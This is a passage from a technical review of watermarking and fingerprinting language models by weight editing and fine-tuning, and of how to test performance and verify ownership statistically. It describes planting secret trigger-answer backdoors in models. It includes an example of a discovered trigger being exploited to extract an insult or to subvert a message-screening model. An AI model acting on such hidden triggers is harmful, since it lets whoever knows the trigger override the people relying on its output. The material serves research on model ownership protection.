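Most of the editing methods that researchers use for watermarks change the feed-forward layers. Inside such a layer, the model first turns the text so far into a long list of numbers called a key, *k*. It then multiplies the key by a table of weights *W* to get another list, the value *v* = *Wk*, which influences the next word. After "The capital of France is", for example, the value should push the model towards "Paris". The owner adds an association in four steps:

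1. Choose the layers to edit. Wang and colleagues use layers 4 to 8 in most of their models.
2. Run the secret question through the model and record its key *k*.
3. Keep the weights frozen and search for a value *v* that makes the model give the desired answer.
4. Calculate a small change Δ to the table, so that (*W* + Δ)*k* comes close to *v* while the values for old keys stay the same.

The last step needs a sample of old keys, which owners typically collect by running about 100,000 passages from Wikipedia through the model. From these they build a projection *P*, which removes from any key the directions that the old keys use. FPEdit takes this step from an earlier editing method called AlphaEdit. For a single new association, the solution reduces to

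Δ = (*v* − *Wk*) *u*ᵀ / (1 + *u*ᵀ*u*), where *u* = *Pk*.

Suppose, for example, that *W* is (2, 0) and an old key is (1, 0), which gives 2, a value the owner wants to keep. The secret question's key is (1, 3), which also gives 2, but the owner needs it to give 12. The projection removes the direction of the old key and leaves *u* = (0, 3). The change is 10 × (0, 3) / (1 + 9) = (0, 3), so the new table is (2, 3). The old key still gives 2, and the secret question's key now gives 2 + 9 = 11, which is close to the target of 12.

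The result falls one short of 12 because the 1 in the denominator reduces the change. A second edit for the remaining gap would add (0, 0.3) and bring the value to 11.9. Editing fails when the secret question's key lies almost entirely along the old direction. If the key had been (1, 0.1), for example, one edit would close only 1% of the gap.

In a real model, old keys use nearly every direction to some extent, so owners treat the directions that the keys use very little as unused. The edit therefore preserves old knowledge only approximately. FPEdit's version also penalises any change that would disturb marks the owner has already inserted.

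### Why the edited marks are not functions

In their paper on function watermarks, Li and colleagues suggested that model editing might one day insert the marked knowledge. Much the same group later concluded in *EditMark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) that a marked function is "too complex" for current editing methods. An edit must make one key lead to a whole program with every number in place, and inserting several functions is harder still. *EditMark* also describes edit entanglement, in which edits for similar questions interfere with one another. Requests for `reverse_fun` and `sort_fun` are very similar, so their keys are likely to be close together.

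The group looked for questions that already have many correct answers. A request for two solutions of (x−1)(x−2)(x−3) = 0 can get "1, 2" or "2, 3", and the owner can let each answer stand for a different message. If a question has *n* solutions and asks for *m* of them in order, it can hold

β = ⌊log₂( n! / (n − m)! )⌋ bits.

One of their example questions asks for five whole numbers that satisfy (x−0)(x−101) < 0. The inequality has 100 solutions, so there are about nine billion possible ordered answers, enough to encode 33 bits. The owner edits the model to give one chosen answer. To limit entanglement, the group had GPT-4o write inequalities in several forms. They also repeat each edit until the remaining gap is small enough, as in the second edit above, and add random noise during editing to make the mark more durable.

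EditMark inserts a 32-bit mark in under 20 seconds, and the owner could read it back every time. Fine-tuning took an average of 6,875 seconds, nearly two hours. The marked answers are true, which meets the correctness condition for a carrier, but the model learns only which of many correct answers to give.

### Trigger-answer pairs that look like knowledge

FPEdit's ten marks look like facts, but most are arbitrary pairs. The trigger "TAXONOMIC GENUS" leads to "CANIS", "INITIAL RELEASE" to "SPRING", and "MODEL OWNER" to "MICROSOFT", even in Meta's LLaMA models. Wang and colleagues chose triggers that resemble short queries and paired them with answers that the unmarked model was unlikely to give. Ordinary editing averages over many surrounding sentences so that a corrected fact holds in any context. FPEdit skips this step because the owner will send the trigger alone.

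Before any attack, all four marked models gave the right answer every time, even though Wang and colleagues sampled each reply with some randomness. When they replaced the plain trigger phrases with strings of gibberish, the success rate fell to about 7%.

Triggers made of plain phrases can draw out the secret answer by accident. In *From Construction to Injection*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested three other models and found that, when marked with FPEdit, they gave the secret answer about 59% of the time if a trigger came at the end of a longer, ordinary sentence. To avoid this, they use triggers that mix languages. They translate some words of an English sentence into other languages, discard versions that are not mixed enough, and keep the one with the lowest perplexity. Few users would type such a sentence by chance, but it still looks fairly natural to a model.

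Their editing method, MCEdit, gives each trigger several acceptable answers, and the owner counts any of them as a match. If a later change to the model suppresses one answer, another may remain. While searching for the value *v*, MCEdit raises the average probability of all the accepted answers and adds a penalty of

max(0, log p(strongest rival) − log p(wanted token) + τ),

where τ is the lead that the wanted token must have. Suppose τ is 1. A wanted token with a probability of 0.6 and a rival with 0.3 give a penalty of 0.31, because the lead is only 0.69. At 0.7 against 0.2 the lead is 1.25 and the penalty disappears. As printed, the formula also counts the other accepted answers as rivals, so answers that begin with different tokens cannot all satisfy it at once.

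Li, Yi and colleagues either solve for the change to the weights as described above or train a second network, called a hypernetwork, to output edited weights that teach the model the pairs while leaving its other knowledge alone. With either method, all three models gave an accepted answer every time before any further modification, while FPEdit's success rate ranged from 80.0% to 99.6%. Part of the advantage may come from the scoring, which accepts any of several answers.

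Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Construction-Driven Injection*, present LCFEdit, which also uses mixed-language triggers but draws them from 12 languages with less training text than English or Chinese. Their theory, which they call the Digital Island hypothesis, is that later fine-tuning, mostly on English, barely touches the weights that handle these languages. They compute an edit Δ that preserves English and Chinese keys, and then shift it towards the directions that the trigger's language uses:

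Δ′ = (1 − α)Δ + αΔP_lang.

Here P_lang is a projection onto those directions, and α is 0.25 for most models. The part of the edit along the language's directions keeps its full strength, while the rest shrinks by a quarter. This step weakens the mathematical guarantee. The original Δ has no effect on the preserved keys, but ΔP_lang can affect them, because they may also lie partly along the trigger language's directions. The measured loss on ordinary tasks was small.

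Cui and colleagues inserted 132 pairs, 11 per language, into models with 0.8 to 9 billion weights. The models gave the right answer to between 93.0% and 99.5% of the triggers. Two of their comparisons need care:

- The fine-tuning baseline scored exactly 49.24% on three models of very different sizes, and most of its results after later modifications were also identical. Separate training runs would hardly agree so closely.
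- They describe their AlphaEdit baseline as LCFEdit without the language step. It scored 56.9% on the smallest model, but when they removed that step from LCFEdit itself, the same model scored 87.8%. Something other than the language step, perhaps the triggers, must account for most of the difference.

They also tested the Digital Island idea by measuring how strongly English fine-tuning pulls on different tokens. The pull on tokens from their triggers was about 24 times weaker than on tokens from plain English triggers. But they measured it in the input embedding table, whereas LCFEdit writes the mark into the feed-forward layers.

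### Generating the weight change from a description

An owner who wants a different mark for each customer's copy has to repeat fine-tuning or editing for every mark. In *Prompt2Fingerprint*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead train a separate network, the generator, to produce the weight changes. The owner describes the mark in a sentence that gives a trigger and the reply to it, such as "Time Changes Everything". From this description, the generator outputs the full LoRA tables *A* and *B* at once.

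Training applies the generator's output to a frozen language model, compares the model's reply with the wanted one, and adjusts the generator to reduce the difference. The change *BA* starts at zero, so the untrained generator leaves the language model unchanged. The training data also includes ordinary instructions to preserve the model's normal behaviour. Training used 1,988 descriptions and took between 25 and 120 hours on one graphics processor, depending on the size of the language model. The generator works only for the model it was trained on.

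Chen and colleagues then tried 300 new descriptions on each of 15 models with up to seven billion weights, and report success rates of 96% to 100%. For each mark, they collected 100 replies to the trigger and 100 to a plain request for the fingerprint message, and counted a success if the first set was significantly more similar to the wanted reply than the second. A model could pass even if it often gave only part of the reply, so these rates are not comparable with the others in this section. The triggers are long jumbles of characters from several scripts, and the replies are unrelated to them.

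### Time, data and number of marks

Only fine-tuning has been used to teach a model a complete invented function that encodes a name. EditMark stores a message in true answers, while FPEdit, MCEdit, LCFEdit and Prompt2Fingerprint insert trigger-answer pairs, which are closer to backdoor watermarks.

| Method | Time | Data | Marks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on functions | About 2 hours in EditMark's comparison | Marked texts and thousands of ordinary conversations | Ten functions holding the same 72-bit word, and lists of up to 240 bits |
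| EditMark | Under 20 seconds | Questions with many answers, and ordinary text for the old keys | A 32-bit message |
| FPEdit | Under 2 minutes | Ten pairs, and ordinary text for the old keys | Ten pairs |
| Prompt2Fingerprint | 25–120 hours once, then one pass per mark | 1,988 descriptions and ordinary instructions | One pair per generated change |

Much of the fine-tuning time probably goes to the ordinary text. Wang and colleagues timed two fine-tuning methods that used eight and ten trigger-answer pairs and far less text, and the methods took just over five and ten minutes. But because these methods trained every weight, they needed at least 120 gigabytes of graphics memory, while FPEdit needed less than 30.

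The generator saves time only for an owner with many customers. Training it takes as long as 13 to 63 fine-tuning runs of 6,875 seconds each. Compared with FPEdit, which takes two minutes per customer, the generator would save time only after 750 to 3,600 customers. These figures are rough because the groups used different models and equipment.

No one has established how many marks a model can hold. Li and colleagues tested no more than ten functions. Wang and colleagues cite a limit of about 3,000 edits before a model's performance suffers substantially, but that figure comes from work on ordinary facts with AlphaEdit. The largest set of edited marks described here is LCFEdit's 132 pairs. Even 3,000 pairs would hold relatively little information, because each pair gives only a yes-or-no answer, whereas one EditMark question can carry 33 bits.

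## Testing whether the model still performs as well

An owner who has taught a model ten marked functions also needs to know how the training affected the model's other abilities. Li and colleagues gave six models four standard tests before and after marking, found similar scores, and concluded that their method preserves performance. But only about 5% of the training texts were marked, so the unmarked texts may have caused any change in the scores.

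### The control model

To separate the two causes, the owner needs the original model, the marked model, and a control that has had the same fine-tuning on the external dataset alone. If S is a model's score on some test, then

S(marked) − S(original) = [S(control) − S(original)] + [S(marked) − S(control)].

The left side is the change that customers would notice. The first bracket is the effect of ordinary fine-tuning, and the second is the effect of the mark. Suppose the original scores 50, the control 53 and the marked model 50. Comparing the marked model with the original shows no change, although the mark lowered the score by three points. If the scores are 60, 55 and 55, the marked model is five points worse than the original, but the drop comes from ordinary fine-tuning.

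For a company that would otherwise have released the original model, the whole change in performance matters, but if the company was going to fine-tune on those conversations anyway, to turn a raw model into a chatbot, only the change caused by the watermark matters.

The control has to match the marked model in everything except the watermark, including the LoRA rank and the number of weight updates. Since the marked texts lengthen the training by 5%, the owner should give the control 5% more ordinary conversations. Models trained on identical data with different random seeds get slightly different scores, so the owner should train several copies of each model and check whether the gap between the marked model and the control exceeds this spread.

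### The 2025 results

Li and colleagues used four tests. BLiMP shows a model pairs of sentences and checks whether it finds the grammatical one more probable. MMLU consists of four-option exam questions on academic and professional subjects. TruthfulQA asks about matters on which many people hold false beliefs, and GLUE collects language tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. These are the average scores of the six models:

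| Test | Original | Function watermark | Backdoor watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 74.7% | 74.3% | 74.3% |
| MMLU | 38.6% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 53.9% | 52.4% | 53.0% |
| GLUE | 57.0% | 58.0% | 57.2% |

The TruthfulQA averages here are calculated from the individual models' scores. Li and colleagues' summary gives 52.9% for the function watermark and 53.9% for the backdoor, which do not match those scores. With the corrected averages, the function watermark's loss is 1.5 points instead of 1.0.

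### What the averages hide

Some individual models' scores changed much more than the averages. On TruthfulQA, Vicuna v1.3 fell from 58.6% to 52.5% and Baize from 59.1% to 53.5%. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so Vicuna's loss is about 50 questions. If each question is scored as right or wrong, a score near 55% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so chance could easily explain a change of one or two points but is unlikely to explain a change of six.

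The three models that their developers had already tuned for conversation (Baize and the two Vicunas) lost 5.0 points on average, while the other three gained 2.1. Fine-tuning on a general set of conversations could well explain both changes, since it would teach a raw model to answer questions but overwrite some of a chat model's better tuning.

The backdoor models' scores support that reading. On TruthfulQA, the backdoor watermark lowered the scores of the same three models as the function watermark and raised the scores of the same three. The two watermarks moved the score in the same direction in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and test. The function watermark changed a score by 2.4 points on average and the backdoor by 2.2, but the two marked versions of a model differed by only 0.8. Li and colleagues attribute the similarity to the external data and tuning method that the two watermarks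 shared.

So the fine-tuning probably caused most of the change, and the particular mark little of it. But the backdoor model is an imperfect control because it also has a mark. If teaching a model any repeated text lowers its score by two points, both versions would lose them, and comparing the two would not reveal the loss. The training sets also differed slightly, since the backdoor texts replaced 5% of the external data while the function texts were added to it. Scores for the six models after the same fine-tuning on the external data alone would show whether adding a mark lowers performance. Li and colleagues fine-tuned unmarked models on Dolly, one of their external datasets, to prepare a merging attack, but they published no benchmark scores for those models.

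### Scores that have no room to fall

A model that guesses on MMLU gets 25%. The smaller Open-LLaMA scored 25.9% before marking, so the test could hardly register damage to it. A simple model of guessing shows how much this matters. If a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, its score is

s = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (s − 0.25)/0.75.

For Open-LLaMA, *k* is 1.2%. If watermarking destroyed a tenth of that knowledge, the score would drop by 0.09 points. For Vicuna v1.5, which scored 52.4%, *k* is 36.5%, and the same proportional loss would lower the score by 2.7 points.

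Wang and colleagues fine-tuned four models directly on their ten trigger-answer pairs, a crude procedure that trains every weight. The MMLU score of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct fell from 63.8% to 29.1%, and that of Mistral-7B from 59.7% to 23.3%. GPT-J, an older model, fell only from 26.9% to 24.2%, so testing it alone would have made the procedure seem nearly harmless.

A damaged model can score higher on some tests. On MultiRC, a reading test, the same LLaMA3 model rose from 31.2% to 57.2% after the training that severely lowered its MMLU score. Several other marked models also scored exactly 57.20%, as one would expect if they gave the same answer to every question. Something similar may have happened in the tests by Li and colleagues. Both sizes of Open-LLaMA scored 50.4% on GLUE with either watermark, and four models are unlikely to get identical scores through skill. For the smaller size, the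 table lists this as a gain of 4.6 points.

### Why the damage stays small

Li and colleagues credit LoRA and a good external dataset for the small changes. LoRA's low rank restricts the correction to a few directions in each table of weights, which leaves the training fewer ways to disturb unrelated behaviour. But it does not limit the size of the correction, and a large change in one direction can still ruin a model.

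The evidence for mixing ordinary text into the training is stronger. Wang and colleagues also tested an older backdoor method that does this with ordinary dialogue. It lowered the average score of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct over 20 tasks from 59.2 to 55.6, while their crude procedure lowered it to 48.5. The other three models' scores rose slightly under the older method. The two methods also used different triggers, so the ordinary dialogue may not explain the whole gap.

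A low watermark ratio should help for the same reason. Correct carriers matter more for harmlessness than for performance. Li and colleagues insist on them, but their scores do not show a benefit. The backdoor models, which learned an irrelevant reply, scored slightly higher than the function models on MMLU and TruthfulQA and slightly lower on GLUE.

### Tests on stronger models

Li and colleagues watermarked models from 2023, most of which scored below 50% on MMLU. More recent experiments used stronger models, but nearly always with other kinds of watermark.

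*EditMark*, by much the same group, covers LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Li and colleagues made ten marked copies of each model, five with 32-bit messages and five with 128-bit messages, and averaged the scores. LLaMA-3-8B scored 67.3% on MMLU before editing, 67.3% with the short messages and 67.0% with the long ones. Across the five models they tested, no average moved by more than half a point on any of the four benchmarks. Averaging over several copies is a better design than testing one marked copy per model, because the result depends less on the particular message. The test also needs no fine-tuning control, since editing involves no external training that could shift the scores.

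FPEdit also barely changed benchmark scores. After editing, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct scored 63.9% on MMLU, against 63.8% before, and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's average over four benchmarks went from 76.80 to 76.89. Li, Yi and colleagues likewise report that their edited marks had a negligible effect. *iSeal* (2025), which uses secret inputs that are not natural language, reports a small loss on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE. The loss was smaller for larger models.

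None of this establishes that function watermarks preserve a model's performance. In *EditMark*, the group fine-tuned function watermarks into LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen-7B and read them back almost every time, but published no benchmark scores for the watermarked models. They nevertheless rated their earlier method as one that reduces performance, and wrote that such watermarks often compromise what the model already knows. That is harsher than the conclusion they drew from their own 2025 table.

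### Damage that multiple-choice tests miss

Choosing among fixed answers requires much less ability than writing a page of text, and a model's performance on the two tasks can differ widely. Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*. They examined an ownership scheme that trains a preference for green tokens into a model's weights, in this case only for French text.

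Watermarking reduced the quality of Llama-3.1-8B's French writing much more than its benchmark accuracy suggested. Accuracy on a set of French benchmarks fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. But when Hwang and colleagues had the model respond to 500 story prompts translated into French, perplexity rose from 4.63 to 28.27, and the average score from a language model judge fell from 7.76 to 3.73. The original evaluation had reported a rise from only 2.15 to 3.08 in a figure labelled perplexity, but its code computed average entropy, which measures how spread out the model's predictions are.

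This happens because the training target raised the odds of every green token against every red one by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, even when the green token made little sense in context. The right answer can still come out ahead in a multiple-choice test, but poor choices accumulate over a long text.

A function watermark does not bias every token, so there is no reason to expect damage of this size. Still, Li and colleagues tested neither free writing nor programming, and damage seems most likely in programming because the carriers are Python functions. An owner could ask the marked model and the control for a few hundred ordinary programs, run them, and count how many work. The owner could also check the same replies to see whether the marked list appears where nobody asked for it.

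Wang and colleagues sent 1,000 ordinary requests to each of their four marked models, and none set off a mark, so the true rate of accidental triggering for such requests is probably below 0.3%. But random requests seldom come near a trigger. Li, Yi and colleagues set off the same kind of mark more than half the time by putting the trigger at the end of a longer sentence. For a function watermark, the useful test requests are those similar to the carrier, such as "write a function that reverses a list".

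### When a mark can be used against its owner

A watermark can make a model worse without changing its benchmark scores. In *Explanation as a Watermark*, Shao, Li and colleagues therefore define a watermark as harmless if the marked model performs about as well as the unmarked one on both ordinary inputs and the secret trigger inputs. Backdoor watermarks meet the first condition but fail the second by design, because the owner recognises the model by its wrong answers to the triggers.

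Li and colleagues give an example of the danger in their preprint. Suppose the trigger is "Less is more" and the planted reply is "NULL". Someone who discovers this can tell the model to answer "NULL" if it admits that a certain person is stupid, and add "Less is more" at the end. The model then replies "NULL", which in this context is an insult. Li and colleagues note that this puts the owner at risk.

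The example is mild, since people can often get a chatbot to produce an insult without any backdoor. The risk is greater when software acts on the reply. If a company uses the marked model to screen incoming messages, a sender who knows the trigger can append it to a message and get the planted reply instead of a verdict.

Function watermarks do much better here. Somebody who learns the name `reverse_fun` can do little more than make the model print a short program with an odd list in it. But function watermarks do not quite pass the second test. The carriers take no input, so `sort_fun` always sorts the same nine numbers. A user who asked for a function of that name to sort any list would get a less useful program than the original model would probably have written. At least one of the ten carriers also fails when run. Both defects are small, and the owner can avoid them by writing functions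 that accept a list and use the marked list only as an example.

Shao and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the answer to the secret trigger correct and hiding the message in how much each part of the trigger affects the model's output. The owner sends many copies of the trigger, each with different parts blanked out, and records how much the output changes. A linear fit then gives each part a weight, and the signs of the weights give the bits of the message. This version of the method requires the model's output probabilities, which a suspect service may not reveal.

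### Easier to fool

Wrong answers learned as a watermark can also weaken a model on inputs that have nothing to do with the trigger. Zhu, Liang and colleagues, in *Reliable Model Watermarking*, studied image classifiers whose owners had planted secret images with deliberately wrong labels, much as Adi and colleagues did. Accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly suffered. Zhu and colleagues then searched for a small alteration δ, within a size limit ε, that would make the classifier mistake one category for another:

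δ* = argmin L(f(x + δ), t), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here *f* is the classifier, *x* an image, *t* the wrong category and L the penalty for not answering *t*. Such attacks succeeded much more often on marked classifiers than on unmarked ones. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts from certain visual features to certain answers, which the network learns in order to memorise the wrong labels. An attacker can find a shortcut by optimisation without knowing the owner's pattern.

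Dropping the fixed pattern and mislabelling images at random does not remove the weakness. Zhu and colleagues took mislabelled images that a classifier had memorised and looked for a single alteration that restored the correct answers when subtracted from every image. They treated that alteration as the hidden cause of the errors and added it to new images to confuse the classifier.

Their remedy uses reasoning similar to that behind function watermarks. They generate unusual images that ordinary classifiers get wrong and train the protected model to label them correctly, so that its correct labels distinguish it from other models. The resulting classifiers resisted alterations better than classifiers with earlier watermarks.

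This indirectly supports marking language models with true content, because the shortcuts came from learned errors and a correct function contains no errors. But a rare name that leads to one fixed list is also a narrow association, and Li and colleagues did not attack their marked models with altered inputs. An owner could search for short strings that make the marked model misbehave, for example by answering requests it should refuse, and run the same search on the control.

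## Proving that a suspect model carries the mark

An owner who finds a suspicious chatbot has to show, using only questions, that it produces the mark and that a model unrelated to the owner's would not. None of the unmarked models that Li and colleagues tested produced the mark, so they conclude that finding it in a suspect is enough to identify a copy. How well this conclusion holds depends mostly on how the owner chose the numbers in the mark.

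### Asking, searching and decoding

Li and colleagues use 110 test questions: 11 short requests, repeated for each of the ten functions with only the name changed. In an earlier version of their paper, they count a hit if the encoded mark appears anywhere in the reply. In the journal version, the owner instead decodes the list in the reply, as in the TIFS example.

Searching works when the owner already knows what to look for. Decoding can also reveal a message the owner did not expect, which is necessary for tracing a leak. Li and colleagues propose a second mark for copies sold to customers. The owner first confirms their own mark and then decodes the customer's. Li and colleagues report no experiment on a model that holds both marks.

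Unlike searching, decoding can identify the wrong customer because of a single incorrect number. The marks for codes K17 and K18, for example, differ only in the last number, 55 or 56. An owner can reduce this risk by giving each customer four numbers drawn at random from 0 to 127. Most pairs of customers will then differ in every position. There are about 268 million such codes, so even with 10,000 customers, a random list of four numbers would match one of them only about once in 27,000 tries.

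### How strictly to compare the replies

Nasery and colleagues describe three rules for deciding whether a reply matches a planted answer, such as "The capital of France is Paris" with the keyword "Paris".

| Rule | Hit if the reply … | "Sure! The capital of France is Paris." | "Paris is the capital of France." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact opening | begins with the planted answer | No | No |
| Anywhere | contains the planted answer | Yes | No |
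| Keyword only | contains the keyword | Yes | Yes |

Stricter rules produce fewer false positives but make it easier for a host to hide the mark by altering the reply. The exact-opening rule works poorly for function watermarks because many chatbots introduce code with a sentence such as "Here is the function". Searching for the list anywhere in the reply avoids that problem and is unaffected by new comments or renamed variables. The owner should remove spaces and line breaks first, because "87,97" and "87, 97" are different strings.

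For a function watermark, the keyword would be part of the list. Matching one number is far too weak a test, since a random list of nine numbers from 0 to 127 has a 6.8% chance of containing an 87. If the owner instead requires seven of the nine numbers in their correct positions, a random list would pass about six times in 100 trillion, so the owner can allow two wrong numbers with almost no risk of a false match.

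Some rules are lenient in another way, accepting one success out of several attempts. When Nasery and colleagues tested the fictional novels of *EditMF*, they also tried asking each question in four wordings and accepting a single correct answer. Instructional Fingerprinting, an older backdoor method, asks eight secret questions and requires only one correct answer. Such rules make false positives more likely. If an unmarked model had a 3% chance of passing each of eight questions, it would pass at least one 22% of the time. These rules are safe only when an unmarked model would almost never write the planted answer.

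### Eight hits in 110 questions

A copy that someone has retrained may produce the mark only occasionally, so the owner needs to know how many hits are enough. In the earlier version of their paper, Li and colleagues use a chi-square test, which measures whether two models' hit rates differ by more than chance would explain. The weakest result in their fine-tuning experiments was a success rate of 7.3%, or 8 hits in 110 questions, against none from an unmarked model. With Yates's correction for small counts, the statistic is

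χ² = N(|ad − bc| − N/2)² / [(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)],

where *a* and *b* are the suspect's hits and misses, *c* and *d* are the unmarked model's, and *N* is the total. With 8, 102, 0 and 110, the result is 6.36. If the two models had the same underlying rate, a difference this large would occur about 1.2% of the time, and Li and colleagues report p = 0.01.

One of the merged models gave a rate of 5.4%, or 6 hits. The reported p-value is 0.08, above the usual limit of 0.05, but the same formula gives a test statistic of 4.28 and p = 0.04, so that model would pass as well.

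The larger problem is that the test treats the 110 questions as independent. They are 11 wordings of ten requests, and a model that writes `sort_fun` for one wording will probably write it for most of the others. If all eight hits came from one function, the suspect reproduces one function in ten and the unmarked model none. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, then gives p = 1, which is no evidence of a difference. If the hits came from eight different functions, the same test gives p = 0.0007. Li and colleagues publish only the totals, so either case is possible. An owner should report hits by function and add new functions instead of new wordings.

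Tests on unmarked models also provide limited evidence. If a model's true false positive rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false positives in 110 independent questions is (1 − f)¹¹⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *f* is 2.7%, so seeing none leaves any rate up to 2.7% possible at 95% confidence. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) uses only 20 questions per protected model, and no false positives in 20 would still be consistent with a rate of 13.9%.

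Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, build this uncertainty into their decision rule. Their method, PROSE, trains a model to end its answers on one subject, such as mathematics, with sentences that follow a few secret patterns of meaning. Any model might write such a sentence by chance, so they count how often it happens. They asked three unmarked models 100 mathematics problems each and found no false positives. Instead of combining these into 0 in 300, which would assume that all three models have the same rate, they took the upper limit for a single model, 2.95%. They then set the number of hits required at

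M·p₀ + √( (M/2) · ln(1/α) ),

where *M* is the number of questions, p₀ the assumed false positive rate and α the accepted risk of accusing an unmarked model. With 100 questions, 2.95% and a risk of one in a thousand, this gives 2.95 + 18.58 = 21.54, so they require 22 hits.

That threshold is cautious because the formula is a general bound. An exact binomial calculation with the same numbers requires only 10 hits. The exact calculation also requires 10 for the test by Li and colleagues, which has 110 questions and a rate of 2.7%. In that test, 8 hits would have a probability of about 1%. All of these figures assume independent questions, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. The assumption is more reasonable for their 100 different problems than for 11 wordings of the same request.

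### Drawing the mark at random

A chi-square test gives a model's output of nine exact numbers no more weight than a correct answer to a quiz question. This wastes most of the evidence, because an unrelated model is very unlikely to write those nine numbers even once. If the owner chooses the numbers at random, they can calculate that probability.

*Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) explains the reasoning for a simple kind of classifier. The owner draws a secret label for each test input, with all *C* labels equally likely. An independent model may have strong habits, such as answering "automobile" to anything strange, but the draw took no account of them. Its chance of matching any one label is therefore exactly 1/*C*, and the chance of *M* or more matches in *K* inputs is

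p = Σ C(K, j) (1/C)ʲ (1 − 1/C)ᴷ⁻ʲ, summed over j from M to K,

where C(K, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* inputs out of *K*. With 100 inputs and ten labels, as in the test by Adi and colleagues, 21 matches are enough to bring p below one in a thousand.

If the owner draws a list of nine numbers at random from 0 to 127, an independent model's reply matches all nine with a probability of 1/128⁹, or about one in nine quintillion. If 1,000 unrelated chatbots were each asked 110 such questions, the chance of any match would be at most about one in 80 trillion. This limit holds even if the questions are not independent, because adding up the individual probabilities can only overstate the chance of a match.

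The codes for "Watermark" were not chosen at random, so this calculation does not apply to the experiments by Li and colleagues. Their evidence against coincidence is that unmarked models did not show the mark. Adding secret random numbers to the codes, as described earlier for the letters TIFS, would give an owner the stronger argument, and anyone who holds those numbers could still read the name.

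Random numbers rule out coincidence, but a suspect model could still carry the mark for other innocent reasons. The paper by Li and colleagues prints its ten functions, so a later model could learn them by training on the paper. For this reason, an owner should never reuse a published carrier. A customer with a valid licence would also run a model that carries the mark. A model can also pick up the mark by training on another model's answers, without anyone copying the weights.

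Unrelated models agree more often when the answers are not random. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) gives shared training text and similar designs as reasons, so it compares each suspect with a baseline from models known to be unrelated. An owner whose mark contains a fixed name should do the same, and include models of the suspect's size and age in the baseline.

### The test for invented facts

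Cui and colleagues, whose Heritage Pie is a made-up Argentine dessert, compare the planted fact with false versions of it. Cui and colleagues write 1,000 control statements that replace Argentina, pheasant, okra and papaya with random alternatives from the same lists, such as France and turkey. They then measure the model's loss on each statement, which is the average surprise per token and falls as the text becomes more familiar. The result is

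z = (loss on the planted fact − average loss on the controls) / standard deviation of the controls.

For example, if the planted fact has a loss of 1.4 and the controls average 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, z is −3. Cui and colleagues treat any z below −1.7 (p of about 0.05) as significant. When they continued training a model with seven billion weights on text that included 1,000 documents about the pie, z was −5.37.

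This test needs the probabilities that the model gives to each token, which many commercial services withhold. For those services, Cui and colleagues ask ordinary questions. They first tuned the same model on TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. They then asked it about each of the pie's attributes 100 times, with different random seeds, and searched the replies for the attribute's exact name. On average, 76.5% of the replies contained the right attribute. To estimate what guessing would achieve, they scored the same replies against random combinations of attributes. The real score was 15.78 standard deviations above the average score for these combinations.

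Under a normal distribution, a z-score of 15.78 corresponds to a probability of about one in 10⁵⁵, which greatly overstates the evidence. The pie was one of 6.25 million possible combinations, so even perfect recall of all four attributes could not give a p-value below one in 6.25 million. The 100 repetitions show that the model answers consistently but add no new facts. One in several million is still excellent evidence, and the owner can strengthen it by planting a second invented item.

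### Questions that do not give the check away

The check works only if the host answers the owner's questions as it would answer anyone else's. Li and colleagues support their claim of stealth with perplexity figures of 11.7 for function texts, 28.2 for backdoor texts and 10.1 for ordinary texts. But they scored each question together with its answer, and a host that screens incoming requests sees only the question. The backdoor score is high partly because the answer, "This is a watermarked output", does not follow from the request. The gap between function and backdoor texts might be smaller on the questions alone, since `reverse_fun` is also an odd word and a short request has few other words to offset it.

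An attacker who holds both the original model and the marked one can compare how well each predicts a text. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, fell from the original model to the marked one by an average of 9.6 for function texts, 7.6 for ordinary texts from the training mixture, and 25.9 for backdoor texts. A fall of 9.6 therefore suggests that the marked model was trained on the text, but not that the text is a watermark. The attacker also has to guess the text before making the comparison.

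The pattern of the requests may matter more than their wording. Few customers would ask for ten functions whose names all end in `_fun`, each in 11 nearly identical ways. An owner could spread the requests over several accounts and weeks and mix them with ordinary programming questions. A random mark also helps, because one full match is convincing and the owner can stop after a few questions. Stopping early keeps the other functions secret for a later dispute.

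With PROSE, any mathematics problem can trigger its sentence patterns, so the owner's requests look like a student's. A single reply is weak evidence, however, so Sun and colleagues need 22 hits. A function watermark requires fewer questions, but they are more unusual.

### When two parties claim the same model

A thief who can't remove the owner's mark may add another and claim to be the real owner. Li and colleagues found that teaching a marked model new marked formulas left the original mark readable in most replies, so such a copy would often carry both. Yao, Song and Jin (2025), in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, point out how a neutral examiner can settle the matter. The owner can hand over a version of the model that contains only the owner's mark. The thief has no version with only the thief's mark, short of training a new model. The examiner can run both sets of questions on both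 models:

| Model | Owner's questions | Thief's questions |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's original | Mark found | No mark |
| The thief's copy | Mark found | Mark found |

Forging is subtler because the forger does not change the model. For a mark in the weights, like Uchida and colleagues', a forger can pick any message and adjust a false secret matrix until multiplying it by the weights gives that message. For a function watermark, a forger could ask the stolen model for some other program, copy the numbers in its reply, and invent a code in which those numbers spell the forger's name. The examiner would find the forged mark in the owner's original as well, so the table above would not help.

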